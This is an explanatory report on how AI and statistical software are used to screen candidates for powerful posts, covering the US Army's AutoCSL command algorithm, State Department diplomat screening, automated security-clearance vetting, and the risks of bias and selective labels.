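# AI screening of people for positions of power and its long-term influence

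## How are people screened for powerful posts, and where does AI come in?

AI screening for positions of power means using software to help decide who is considered for posts such as military commander, ambassador, agency head, chief executive or board member. Screening is any step that narrows the pool of candidates before someone makes the final choice, and a screening model is software that scores, ranks, summarises or flags those candidates. A person usually still signs the appointment, so the concern is mostly about which names reach that person. If a model consistently favours one kind of candidate over another who is equally qualified, which is called a model preference here, the group of people who hold power could change after many appointments, even though each appointment looks ordinary on its own.

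It is hard to establish how widely such software is used in senior selection, and most of the figures come from ordinary hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), an economics paper on résumé screening at a large US company, cites a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers in the US, the UK and Germany used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. It also cites a report that eight of the ten largest US federal agencies screen candidates by algorithm for at least some jobs. The paper adds that algorithms rarely make the final hiring decision and are used mostly in the early stages. The Australian Public Service Commission's guidance page, *AI in recruitment*, describes AI tools as increasingly common in government hiring, and gave agencies until 1 June 2026 to put a set of principles into practice.

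### One post, step by step

A government might need to appoint a new head of its energy regulator for a six-year term. The job would require a security clearance, and a minister would make the appointment. Ministerial appointments are common in the UK, where ministers and their delegates make over 1,000 regulated public appointments a year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Pre-appointment scrutiny by House of Commons select committees* (2026).

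Officials first write down what the job requires. In February 2026 the UK government said that hiring for the senior civil service was changing to place greater value on frontline delivery, innovation and private-sector experience (Parallel Parliament, *Senior Civil Servants*, 2026). A language model can draft the criteria or turn a broad aim like "innovation" into points on a scoring sheet, and its wording then determines what counts as evidence of innovation.

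The next step is the longlist, the first set of names considered before anyone looks at them closely. Some people apply, and others come from search firms or personal recommendations. Software can search career databases for more. Machine learning may also affect the list without anyone in the ministry having asked for it, because job platforms such as LinkedIn use it to decide which applicants to recommend. The US Army has used an algorithm to draw up the official list of officers invited to compete for battalion command, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations for battalion commander* (2023).

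Say the regulator's longlist has 200 names, and someone has to cut it to about ten. People do this kind of work fast. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. A model can score all 200 files, or write a half-page summary of each for a panel that may then never open the original. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in recruitment* (2026) permit AI help with shortlisting if humans keep oversight, for example by having the selection panel check a random sample of applications against the tool's results.

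Vetting assesses a person's trustworthiness, loyalty and risk rather than their ability. It happens at different points in different selection processes. In the US federal government it begins only after a conditional job offer, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues from the research organisation RAND. The applicant fills in a questionnaire, the agency runs an initial screening against credit, identity and law-enforcement databases, and an investigator checks the person's background. A trained official then decides whether to grant or deny a clearance, a step called adjudication. Software can affect who stays in office as well as who gets in, because an automated system called continuous vetting keeps checking people already in post against seven categories of information, including foreign travel, credit and criminal activity.

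The panel interviews the remaining candidates. Software can propose questions, transcribe the answers, and score or summarize them. The minister then chooses, usually from very few names. According to older Welsh Government guidance (2019), three to five credible candidates are often enough to give ministers a choice. At this stage, the software may do no more than produce a briefing that compares the finalists. Ministers keep a good deal of freedom. UK Government guidance from before an October 2025 update let them reject the panel's advice, rerun the competition, or appoint someone the panel had judged not appointable, as long as they justified it publicly.

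### Why the early cuts matter most

That freedom is limited in practice because a minister cannot choose someone she has never heard of. The interview panel or the minister can catch a weak candidate whom the scoring step lets through, but nobody later in the process has any reason to notice that it removed a strong one.

The early cuts are also by far the largest. The company that Li and colleagues studied received about 200 applications per opening, rejected 95% of applicants at résumé review, and hired roughly one in ten of those it interviewed. For each opening, that means about 190 people were rejected on their résumés and nine at all later stages combined. These figures are for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. A search for a regulator may start from a smaller pool, but a process that ends with three to five names on a minister's desk narrows the field in much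 the same way.

A random check of the Australian kind returns some rejected files to human reviewers. But with a sample of 20 from 200, a candidate the tool wrongly rejected has a one in ten chance of a second look, so the check is better suited to revealing a pattern across many rejections than to correcting individual mistakes.

### Two kinds of screening model

The older kind of AI screening tool is a statistical model trained on past decisions. A developer turns each earlier candidate's file into a row of facts (for example, degrees, postings and words in an evaluation) and adds a known outcome, such as whether the person got the job. A fitting procedure then finds the weights on those facts that best reproduce the outcomes. In the simplest version, a new candidate's score is the sum of the weights for the facts that apply to her. Using US Air Force personnel records, Schulker, Williams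 and colleagues (2024) found in *The Personnel Records Scoring System* that linear models based on the presence or absence of key terms predicted about as well as deep learning. A person can also read the linear models' weights.

The fitting procedure picks up whatever past panels rewarded, including things nobody meant to reward. Li and colleagues describe an audit of one résumé model, which found that the two variables it favoured most were the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

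A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can rank candidates without learning from an organisation's past decisions, because its developer has already trained it on enormous quantities of general text. A ministry official writes an instruction, such as "rank these people for head of the energy regulator against these six criteria", attaches the files, and gets back a ranking with reasons. This is convenient for a post that comes up once in six years and so has few past cases to learn from. But the way the model judges candidates depends on its training text, the developer's later tuning and the wording of the instruction, and the ministry normally controls only the wording. An investigator who suspects a statistical model can start with the organisation's past decisions, but those may not help explain a language model's ranking. The ranking can also change when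 the supplier replaces the model, even if the ministry keeps the same criteria.

### The missing record of the rejected

Suppose the ministry trains a statistical model on 100 past candidates, 50 of them career officials and 50 from outside government. Earlier panels appointed 20 of the officials and two of the outsiders. Of those appointed, 12 officials (60%) and one outsider (50%) did well in the job, so the model will tend to score officials higher. But the outsiders' rate is based on only two people, and the record doesn't show how the 30 rejected officials or the 48 rejected outsiders would have done.

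Performance can be observed only for people who were selected, which is known as the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Using a screening model does not solve the problem, because the people it screens out produce no results that could correct the model. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) writes that the core difficulty is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process the system is supposed to improve.

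A model trained on a biased manager's hiring records can repeat his prejudice or reverse it. In an example from *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), a manager who feels threatened by competent women hires only women with below-average interviews. The women in his data are then a weak sample, and a model trained on them will tend to underrate women in general. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes the opposite case, in which a biased manager holds Black applicants to a higher standard. The few he hires are unusually strong in ways that the files do not show, so a model trained on their performance rates Black applicants more highly. This reversal depends on the model learning from performance. If it learns from who got the job, it reproduces the manager's bias. For powerful posts, past selection decisions may be the only outcome available to train on, because people rarely agree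 on how well an ambassador or a regulator has done.

Li and colleagues tested a partial remedy on archived data from 88,666 applications. A standard model ranks applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The researchers' alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty, so when two applicants have equal estimates, it picks the one it has less information about and then learns from the result. Human recruiters had given 9.4% of interviews to Black or Hispanic applicants. The standard model would have reduced that share to 4.2%, and the alternative would have raised it to 24.3%. The firm would eventually have hired an estimated 32% of the standard model's interviewees, 27% of the alternative's and 10% of the human recruiters'.

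The economists had to estimate those hiring rates from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed, since most of the applicants the models would have picked never had an interview. They could defend this because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standardised form. But senior appointments depend heavily on reputation and private conversation, little of which is recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the case where the decision-maker had information missing from the records. Without further assumptions, the data then narrow the answer only to a range. A government also cannot appoint a few dozen regulators as an experiment.

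### Appointments as a source of lasting power

An appointment has effects long after the selection. The head of a regulator, for example, might make decisions for six years, and she also hires deputies, sits on panels for other posts and becomes a plausible candidate for bigger ones. Armies and diplomatic corps mostly promote from within, so the people who pass at one rank are nearly the whole pool for the next.

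The standard historical case is the secretariat of the Soviet Communist Party in the 1920s. In April 1922 the party made Joseph Stalin its general secretary, a managerial post for tidying up administration and supervising staff, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*. The party already had a system for placing officials, which Lewin (2003), in *Rebuilding the Soviet nomenklatura 1945-1948*, traces to the civil war, when capable people were scarce. The party's statute required local organisations to elect their secretaries, but the centre began sending a candidate, whom the members promptly elected, and the practice continued. A single department placed 10,351 officials in 1922. The central lists covered 1,535 important posts by mid-1926 and more than 41,000 by 1946.

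Many historians have drawn from this what *Stalin as General Secretary* (Harris, 2009) describes as the common story of a "circular flow of power", in which Stalin appointed the secretaries, they voted for him at party congresses, and he used the votes to remove his rivals. Harris thinks this story is wrong about loyalty. *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (Harris, 2017) uses the secretariat's records to show that the office could barely cope and was mostly assigning people "completely blindly", with very little sign that it picked them for loyalty to Stalin. Harris argues that provincial officials sided with the leadership because they expected open party elections to make chaotic local government worse. *The Left Opposition and the practices of parliamentarianism within the Bolshevik Party* (Reznik) gives the apparatus a more active part in the contest of 1923–24, and finds that the opposition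 faced harder conditions further from Moscow.

So the case is weaker evidence than its popular version suggests, and Lewin also warns against treating the appointment lists as the explanation for the whole system. Despite the dispute, it still shows that real choice moved from local members to a central office, at first without anyone intending it, and did not move back. Selection for training also had delayed effects. *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite, 1928-1939* recounts that the regime sent over 100,000 workers and Communists to higher technical schools during the First Five-Year Plan. When the Great Purge later emptied the senior posts, these people filled them.

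### The chain of claims

The argument that AI screening could have a long-term influence on how power is used needs four things to be true:

1. A screening model has a preference between equally qualified people.
2. The preference survives human review, because reviewers follow the scores or never see the people whom the model removed.
3. It accumulates over the steps of a selection and over years of appointments.
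4. The people it favours act differently in office from those who would otherwise have held the posts.

The fourth claim needs its own evidence, because the other three could be true without it. A model could fill a ministry with graduates of two universities, or with people who write in a certain style, and policy might stay the same. The rejected candidates would then have a grievance even though the use of power had not changed. To show that screening changed how power was used, someone would need to compare what different kinds of people do in similar posts under similar pressures. That is difficult even with hindsight. Soviet provincial secretaries did back the central leadership that had appointed them, but historians still disagree about whether the appointments were the reason, even though the archives have been open since 1991.

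## How is AI used to select military commanders and diplomats?

The best-documented use of AI to screen people for a powerful post is in the US Army. Since 2023 it has used an algorithm called AutoCSL to choose which officers to invite to compete for command of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. Officers who command battalions well are in line for larger commands, so a pattern in AutoCSL's selections could affect who leads the Army years later. The other main case is the US State Department, which has used software to score the essays of would-be diplomats. In 2025 it also planned to have a chatbot pick the members of its promotion panels.

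### How the Army's algorithm works

Under the old system, senior officers travelled to Fort Knox in Kentucky and spent weeks reading files to rank the eligible officers. The Army invited the highest-ranked to a second round, the Command Assessment Program, which uses interviews and tests to determine who is fit to command. DefenseScoop reported that a senior personnel official asked whether software could replace the first round, because running two boards took up so much of senior officers' time.

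AutoCSL uses three parts of each officer's past evaluation reports. One is the senior rater narrative, a few hundred characters of free text that usually follow a set format. The other two are block checks, in which the senior rater and the rater each tick a box to show how the officer compares with others. Raters can put at most 49% of officers in the top box, so an officer who would get it in a weak group may miss it in a strong one.

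The developers, led by Major Tom Malejko, trained the algorithm on about 300,000 past evaluations. It is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about an evaluation, such as whether the senior rater ticked the top box or whether the narrative contains a certain phrase. Training builds each tree from a different random sample of past evaluations, and at each fork it picks the question that best separates high human scores from low ones. To score a new evaluation, the algorithm averages the scores from all the trees.

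DefenseScoop's article mistakenly lists the random forest among "generative AI models", which produce new text or images, as chatbots do. The random forest produces only a score. Malejko called it "relatively naive" compared with ChatGPT, and said its simplicity let his team see why it gave the scores it did. His director, Colonel Kristin Saling, said the model was about as accurate as some of the more complex ones they tried, much as Schulker and colleagues found with Air Force records.

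In its first official use, in 2023, AutoCSL cut a job that had taken up to eight weeks to less than 18 hours. The team ran it on a Thursday night and sent the ranking to the Army's branches, such as infantry and armour. The branches checked it on Friday morning, and a general had the approved list by about two that afternoon. Army leaders made just over a dozen substitutions, mostly to add promising officers they thought the algorithm had missed. The number of invitations was roughly the same as in earlier years.

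### What the accuracy figure measures

The Army's main evidence for AutoCSL is that it scored 96.4% of evaluations within half a point of a human's score. This figure measures agreement with human reviewers, not whether the officers with high scores went on to command well.

A model trained on human scores learns whatever influenced those scores. Suppose reviewers tended to give an extra quarter-point to narratives that mention combat, whether or not combat experience makes a better commander. The model would match their scores more closely if it gave the same bonus, and a model that matched them perfectly would have copied all of the reviewers' shared preferences.

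AutoCSL could rate officers more uniformly than the human reviewers it imitates. Reviewers disagree with one another, so an officer whom one undervalues may do better with the next, whereas AutoCSL applies the same learned criteria to every file until someone retrains it.

Women and minority officers tend to have weaker old file scores than white men, Saling told DefenseScoop. She said many of the white men are in armour and infantry, which have some of the most prestigious commands, but the Army did not yet know how much of the gap this explained. Malejko's team left race, gender and branch out of the training data and used them only to check the results for bias. The algorithm therefore can't use those fields directly, but it can still learn any differences in how raters write about people or which box they tick.

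The accuracy figure also describes single evaluations, whereas the Army ranks officers on their whole files. If errors of more than half a point fell at random, an officer with five evaluations would have about a one in six chance of having at least one. Random errors would partly cancel out across a file, but consistent ones would not. If an officer's five evaluations were each scored 0.4 points too low, all five would count as accurate, but the officer could still fall below the cut-off.

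When the team looked into cases where the algorithm's score differed sharply from the human one, it found reviewers who had missed something or marked too harshly, and officers who had lost out because their rater wrote badly. Saling thought the algorithm had been the fairer judge in several of these cases. That is plausible, since a consistent procedure avoids one person's lapse of attention. But this kind of check can't find a preference that most reviewers shared. The algorithm and the reviewers agree on the files it affected, so nobody has a reason to look at them again.

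### The year it left out military intelligence

One year the algorithm left military intelligence officers off the invitation list, and staff had to add back more than 30 officers. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to 'augment' selection process* reports that Major General Hope Rampy, who heads the Army's Human Resources Command, described the error at a conference in October 2025 and attributed it to the wording of evaluation reports in certain branches.

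The design of AutoCSL suggests how this could have happened. Raters in different branches praise different things. If most of the high-scoring narratives in the training data came from combat branches, the trees would mainly test for those branches' phrases. Equally strong praise of an intelligence officer might contain few of those phrases, though a human reviewer would probably have recognised it as praise. If this explanation is right, the algorithm introduced a new preference rather than copying an old human one, even though branch was not one of its inputs.

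This error was unusually easy to spot, because leaders are likely to notice when a whole branch is missing and the Army sends the list to the branches for checking. If the algorithm had instead underrated one officer because her rater had an odd way of writing, her absence from a long list would have been easy to miss, and someone would have had to remember her and nominate her. The substitution process therefore favors officers whom their leaders already know and like.

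Rampy said the algorithm had improved, and that last year people had to add back only a handful of officers. The trade publication MeriTalk put the number at fewer than five a year. This number is weak evidence of improvement because it counts only the omissions that people noticed. It would also fall if leaders came to trust the list and checked it less, as research on how reviewers follow AI advice suggests they might. The figures also don't show a steady trend. Leaders made just over a dozen substitutions to the first official list in 2023, so the year with more than 30 was probably later. However, Rampy also spoke of four years of use, which would put the start before 2023.

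Rampy credited the improvement to retraining. Malejko's team planned to retrain the algorithm in autumn 2023 on the latest evaluations, so that it would recognize new terms and new types of unit. But retraining also requires human scores, and the algorithm has replaced the board that produced them. Unless the Army has people score some files for this purpose, each retraining must depend on ageing human scores, on the few corrections that leaders make, or on the algorithm's own past output, which would reinforce its existing scoring patterns.

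### Promotion boards in the Army and Air Force

At the same conference, Army officials said they were testing AI on promotion boards for non-commissioned officers, the sergeants who lead and train enlisted soldiers. These boards review thousands of records and must currently give a merit score even to soldiers with no realistic chance of promotion. The tool checks for prerequisites, such as particular courses or past jobs, and scores evaluation reports.

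The risk is much greater in scoring soldiers than in checking verifiable facts, such as whether they took a course. Malejko also described the aim as screening out people who are "not really competitive", which is a judgement about quality. If the tool learns that judgement from old board scores, it has the same problem as AutoCSL.

The officials said the tool ignores names, branches and ranks, and that a team reviews each step for bias. Ignoring a field may not be enough, however. In the military intelligence case, AutoCSL's developers had also left branch out of its training, but the wording of the reports still revealed it.

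Sergeants have much less power than commanders, but the Army described the test as a way to learn lessons for officer promotion boards. Malejko said the Army would first need more authority from Congress. Federal law sets out how boards recommend officers for promotion and forbids officials from using unauthorised means to influence board members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a briefing on promotions and dismissals. AutoCSL could go ahead without new authority, probably because an invitation to compete for command is not a promotion.

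Congress would most naturally grant it in the annual defence bill, but the bill for fiscal 2027 shows little sign of doing so. The House committee's version, U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has eight sections on officer policy, and none of their titles refers to AI or algorithms. One section concerns selection boards. In the subcommittee's draft, House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, that section changes who must sit on certain boards and makes it easier to keep some officers on active duty without convening a board.

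The closest provision in that draft is a pilot programme for soldiers' digital records. It would have the Army deploy "analytics and decision-support tools" for decisions about readiness and retention, and tell Congress what further authority it needs. The pilot could lead to a later request on promotions, but it would not itself let the Army use AI on officer boards. The Congressional Research Service describes promotion provisions from the Senate committee that deal with notifying Congress when officials delay promotions, withhold nominations or remove senior officers.

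The House had passed its bill by 29 July 2026 (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). Two days earlier, the Senate was still trying to open debate on its own bill (LegiScan, 2026, *US SB4784*). Amendments or a compromise between the two chambers could still change these provisions.

The defence law for fiscal 2026 requires notice to Congress if the president or the defence secretary removes an officer's name from a selection board's report for any reason other than misconduct. But if software screened officers before the board met, those it rejected might never appear in the report. The rule would not apply then, because nobody would have removed their names. If Congress authorises AI for officer boards, it could close this gap by requiring the services to report whom the software screens out.

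The Air Force is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe, its most senior enlisted leader, said the service was running experiments that looked at how it had made past promotion and award decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*. He said AI would automate parts of the process to make the material easy for a person to take in, but would not make the selections.

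Even without scoring candidates, software that condenses a 20-year record into a page can affect who gets promoted, because it determines which achievements the reviewer sees first and which she may never see. Omitting an unusual posting can hurt a candidate's chances as much as a low score would. The omission may also be harder to detect, because there is no score to compare across groups.

The Army's personnel office is also bringing in newer AI, but for administrative work. According to Salesforce, Human Resources Command has approved the company's autonomous agents for work with sensitive information (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*). These agents do not select commanders, but they could make selection tools easier to add later if they handle the same personnel files.

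### Scoring the essays of would-be diplomats

AutoCSL screens people in the middle of their careers, while the State Department's essay scorer affects who joins the Foreign Service, the US corps of career diplomats. Thousands of people apply each year, and the department accepts a few hundred, most of whom can stay for at least 20 years.

For decades, applicants to the U.S. State Department's Foreign Service first had to pass a written test. In 2022 the department began combining the test result with a software score, as Keohan and Kralev reported in *Want to Be a Diplomat?* (2022). The software assessed each applicant's education, work experience and six essays. The department then ranked applicants within each career track, such as political or consular work, and sent only the top tier to human assessors, who scored the files by hand and invited the best candidates to an oral assessment.

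A private company wrote the software, which learned from thousands of essays that the department's assessors had scored on 13 dimensions, including composure and cultural adaptability. Like AutoCSL, it could therefore inherit the assessors' tastes. Composure is hard to judge from an essay, and an assessor might reward a calm and polished style instead. The department would not disclose how the software worked because it was proprietary. Jefferson Smith, the department's director of talent acquisition, said that nobody had programmed it to look for specific keywords, but a model trained on scored essays can learn which words and phrases go with high marks.

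Smith also said that assessors regularly tested the software and added new scores with each group of applicants. But under the 2022 system, assessors scored by hand only the files that had passed the first cut. This is the selective labels problem again, though here it is fairly easy to fix. The department could ask assessors to score a random sample of the rejected files, because they can read a rejected applicant's essay even though they can't observe how that applicant would have performed in the job.

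The State Department had been using the software since 2015, at first only on people who had already passed the test. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, learned this only in 2022. Its president, Eric Rubin, said the department had still not been open enough about how the algorithm worked. The department apologised for not consulting the union and briefed it. Rubin accepted that there were too many applicants for assessors to read every essay. He cautiously supported the reform, but he wanted to see figures on its results and expected regular reviews.

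Those figures would help show whether the reform made the service more diverse, which a deputy secretary of state told senators was its purpose. It could have done so by giving applicants credit for experience that a written test misses. It could also have made the service less diverse if past assessors had favoured a style of writing that some groups learn more often than others. We can't tell from the design alone which effect is more likely.

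The union had a direct interest in diplomatic hiring, yet it did not know about the software for seven years. A lack of news about other foreign ministries is therefore only weak evidence that they do not use such tools. Applicants in those years would also have had little chance to challenge a score, since they would not have known that software had produced it.

It is unclear whether the department still uses the scorer. In an online answer to applicants from March 2023, the State Department says that evaluation panels look at the "total candidate" and rank everyone in a career track, and it does not mention scoring software. But officials had publicly confirmed the software's role less than a year earlier, so the omission is not good evidence that the department had stopped using it. Another answer, from September 2023, bans applicants from using AI tools to help with their written responses.

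### A chatbot to pick the promotion panels

Each year, panels called Foreign Service Selection Boards review US diplomats' records and recommend whom to promote. In June 2025 a State Department cable told staff that a chatbot called StateChat would help choose the officers who sit on these panels, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI*. StateChat is an in-house tool built with technology from Palantir and Microsoft. The department told Reuters that the evaluations themselves "will not be done by AI".

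That statement does not rule out indirect influence. A panel member who has spent her career on trade may value different work from one who has spent hers on security, so the choice of members can affect which diplomats are promoted. This could happen without any diplomat seeing a machine score, and the people who signed the recommendations would still have made up their own minds.

According to the cable, StateChat would "perform unbiased selection" using officers' skill codes and grades, and the department would then screen the list for disciplinary and security problems. Skill codes and grades are a sensible way to determine eligibility, but they cannot distinguish officers who share both, so the selection must also depend on something else when there are more eligible officers than seats. If StateChat only filters a database and the department then draws names at random, there is little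 room to favor particular officers. If officials give the chatbot a list of names and ask it to pick, its choices could depend on the order of the list or on the names themselves.

The old method was not transparent either. *Foreign Service Promotions* (GAO, 2024), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the department had generally followed its seven requirements for who sits on the boards but had not fully documented what those requirements meant. For example, the law calls for a "substantial number of women", and officials said they met this requirement by putting at least one woman on each board. From 2019 to 2023, women and historically disadvantaged racial groups generally had a larger share of board seats than of Foreign Service jobs, while people with disabilities had a smaller share.

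Those figures are a baseline for checking boards that StateChat helps to choose, but a change in membership would not by itself show that the chatbot was biased. The month before the cable, the department had abruptly postponed the boards and dismissed members it had already chosen. The cable, as Reuters described it, did not mention the representation of women or minorities, and the department later told GAO that it had eliminated illegal quotas. A change in membership could therefore come from the new policy, the chatbot or both. To isolate the chatbot's effect, an auditor would need the full list of eligible officers and the exact instruction that officials gave StateChat, and could then run the selection many times and compare the results with random draws from the same list.

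## How is AI used in security clearances and political appointments?

The Army and State Department tools are meant to assess how good a candidate is. Security clearances and political appointments depend more on whether a person can be trusted, for example to keep secrets or carry out a president's agenda. Software has fewer examples to learn from in these cases, because serious betrayals are rare and some are never discovered. Vetting is also used mostly to rule people out, so even a candidate who is everyone's first choice can lose the post.

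The US government has automated a good deal of its clearance process, apparently with fairly simple rules, and officials say they are adding AI. There is no good public evidence that AI has chosen political appointees in the US or decided promotions in China. Journalists who covered the loyalty screening of US appointees in 2025 described people doing it.

### Where automation sits in a US clearance

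Access to classified US information requires a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret clearance. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95% of federal background investigations, according to Walsh and colleagues. In *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*, Overbaugh (2026), then DCSA's acting director, reported 426,400 investigations at Secret level and 142,800 at Top Secret level in fiscal 2025. Many political appointees need clearances too. In early 2025, 400 of the first 2,000 people offered jobs by the Trump White House were still waiting for clearances and ethics information, according to the Washington Examiner's *How White House 'customer service' office is handpicking Trump's top hires*.

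A false or missing answer on the vetting questionnaire can lead to a denial. After the first database checks, an agency may let the applicant start work early, for example on an interim clearance. Automation seems to have gone furthest at this stage. Overbaugh told Congress in February 2026 that DCSA was expanding interim Secret clearances, which agencies would grant to eligible people "through automated business rules" while the full investigation continued. For some public trust jobs, which carry responsibility but no access to secrets, eligible people would get a final decision through these rules.

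A business rule is a fixed condition written in advance. A made-up example is "no arrests in the past ten years and no unpaid debts above $5,000". The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) describes eVetting, a service that "automates the adjudication of less complex cases" and saves agencies a manual review. The council, which oversees vetting reform, reports that 39 agencies use eVetting, out of a target of 68. Neither Overbaugh nor the council lists the actual rules.

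Officials describe these rules as a way to approve people. Someone who fails them presumably goes to a human adjudicator, so the likely result is a delay. In the spring of 2026, the average investigation for a high-risk position took 82 days. Walsh and colleagues note that failing to get early approval does not affect the final decision. But an agency in a hurry may prefer a candidate who can start sooner, and a simple rule is most likely to delay someone with an unusual history, such as years spent abroad.

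After a full investigation, an adjudicator weighs the file against national guidelines. Agencies differ in their judgments, because one may accept a risk that another would not. DCSA (2026) promised in its June strategic plan that "people will own every trust decision". This seems to conflict with eVetting, which decides cases by rule, unless approving the rule counts as owning the decision. The plan also calls for "decision-support tooling" and for sorting cases by risk, which would affect how closely people read each file.

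The last step is continuous vetting, in which an automated alert, such as one about an arrest, prompts further investigation. Walsh and colleagues write that the whole federal workforce is now enrolled, but the Performance Accountability Council puts coverage at 78%. Those not enrolled appear to be mostly in public trust and low-risk jobs. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0* (2026) records a Pentagon official's testimony from July 2024 that her department had already enrolled everyone in its national security workforce.

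Clearance holders also used to undergo a new background investigation every five to ten years, even if nothing had gone wrong. DCSA ended these reviews at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Investigators now usually take a closer look only after an alert, a report from a colleague, or a disclosure by the clearance holder. The new system may well catch trouble sooner, and the Pentagon official said it already did. However, scheduled reviews could turn up problems that the automated checks had missed, so without them the government has lost one of its few ways to estimate how much the checks miss.

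### What DCSA has said about its AI

In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at DCSA, told a conference that the agency wanted AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a human with supporting evidence. He also said AI could cut parts of the vetting process from "months to hours", according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*.

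Software can make most of a judgement through small decisions about the evidence. If it classes a late mortgage payment as trivial, a cousin overseas as a foreign contact and a former boss's lukewarm reference as a warning sign, it has settled much of what the analyst will think about. Nehmer hoped that the senior analyst would look at the package and say "this is exactly the conclusion I will come to". But an analyst who sees mainly the evidence for a conclusion will tend to agree with it, so a high rate of agreement would not show that the software was right.

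It is also unclear how far Nehmer's remarks applied to individuals. DCSA vets companies as well as people, and he estimated that a change in defence purchasing would leave it with some 43,000 clearance requests a year, far fewer than the roughly 569,000 Secret and Top Secret investigations it carried out in fiscal 2025. His figure may cover only companies, or only the extra requests. If he was talking mainly about companies, "months to hours" is weak evidence of how DCSA decides on a prospective ambassador.

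In August 2025, James Shappell, who runs DCSA's centre for insider threats, described a different project (MeriTalk and CDO Magazine, *DCSA Taps AI and Expert Judgment Tools to Spot Insider Threats*, 2025). An insider threat is someone who could use their legitimate access to do harm. His centre is bringing the agency's data together and matching it to two existing threat-assessment tools, WAVR-21 for workplace violence and TRAP-18 for terrorist radicalisation. With either tool, a trained assessor works through a fixed set of warning signs and then forms an overall view. Shappell said the matching would expose gaps in the data and bring a human analyst in sooner.

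He pointed out that the two tools "already have research behind them". Starting with them is better than inventing warning signs, but assessors normally use such tools on one person who has already worried somebody. Searching a whole workforce's records for the same signs is a different task, because nearly all the employees are harmless. Some signs, such as telling a friend about a plan to hurt someone, also rarely appear in personnel data.

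Nehmer did not name the AI systems he had in mind. Neither he, Shappell nor the strategic plan reported an error rate or how often analysts overrule the software. The plan sets a target of at least ten AI pilot projects in production by early 2027, with measurable savings in cost or time, but no target for accuracy.

Outsiders would struggle to check even whether AI saves time. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reviewed clearance data from seven agencies and found more than 60% of it unreliable. Of the figures on how long clearances took, 86% were inaccurate, and much of the data that Congress and the public saw for 2020 to 2024 understated the delays. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018, partly because the government had no measures of the quality of investigations. Without such measures, it would be hard to show whether AI had made decisions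 better or worse.

DCSA's plans may also be delayed. The computer system meant to support them was due in 2019, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026), and DCSA now expects to finish it in fiscal 2028.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a tool screens a million clearance holders, 1% of whom have a real problem. It flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, since DCSA's real ones are not public.

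| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| No real problem | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 people flagged, only 9,000, or about 15%, have a real problem. The tool wrongly flags just 5% of harmless people, but there are so many of them that they make up most of the flags. For half the flags to be right, the tool would have to wrongly flag about 0.9% of harmless people while still catching as many of those with a real problem.

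A tool like this can still be useful. A flagged person is 15 times as likely to have a problem as someone picked at random, and investigators can look into 58,500 people more easily than a million. But reviewers may treat a flag as a sign of probable guilt, when five out of six flagged people have done nothing wrong. Reviewers also need time to work out which flagged people have a problem. DCSA's stock of open investigations rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in the spring of 2026, and the Performance Accountability Council attributes the rise partly to follow-up work on continuous vetting alerts.

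Being wrongly flagged can end a person's career. If a job requires a clearance, the employer can withdraw an offer or dismiss someone who loses eligibility. The person may be able to appeal, depending on the agency, but even if a reviewer eventually clears them, a promotion or posting may already have gone to someone else. If the reviewer upholds the flag, a wrongful denial looks the same in the records as a correct one because of the selective labels problem.

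The 1,000 people the tool misses also stay hidden, because they keep their access and nobody investigates them. The agency learns of the error only if one of them does harm and gets caught. That can become a national scandal, and an agency is far more likely to be blamed for approving that person's clearance than for turning down a loyal official. An agency that worries about blame therefore has a reason to make its tool flag more people, even if most of the additional flags are wrong.

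False flags affect who holds power more when they repeatedly fall on the same kind of person. If the tool checked a harmless official once a year, with an independent 5% chance of a false flag each time, the official would have about a 64% chance of at least one false flag in a 20-year career. At 1%, the chance would be about 18%. In practice, the errors would probably not be independent. Continuous vetting checks foreign travel and credit, among other things, so an official who travels a lot or grew up poor might set off alerts repeatedly, while a colleague with a settled life and family money sets off none. If reviewers did not fully correct for this, the colleague would be more likely to reach the most senior positions, although both were equally trustworthy.

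### Loyalty screening of US appointees

A US president fills about 4,000 political posts, and every White House screens the candidates. *Loyalty tests and MAGA checks*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times in January 2025, described unusually intense screening under President Trump. Applicants were asked on a form how they had supported him in the 2024 election and told to list their social media accounts. Screening teams went to federal agencies. Anonymous officials said that one negative post, or a photograph with a Trump opponent, had been enough to stop or delay some applications. A White House spokesperson replied that the administration's hires should align with its mission.

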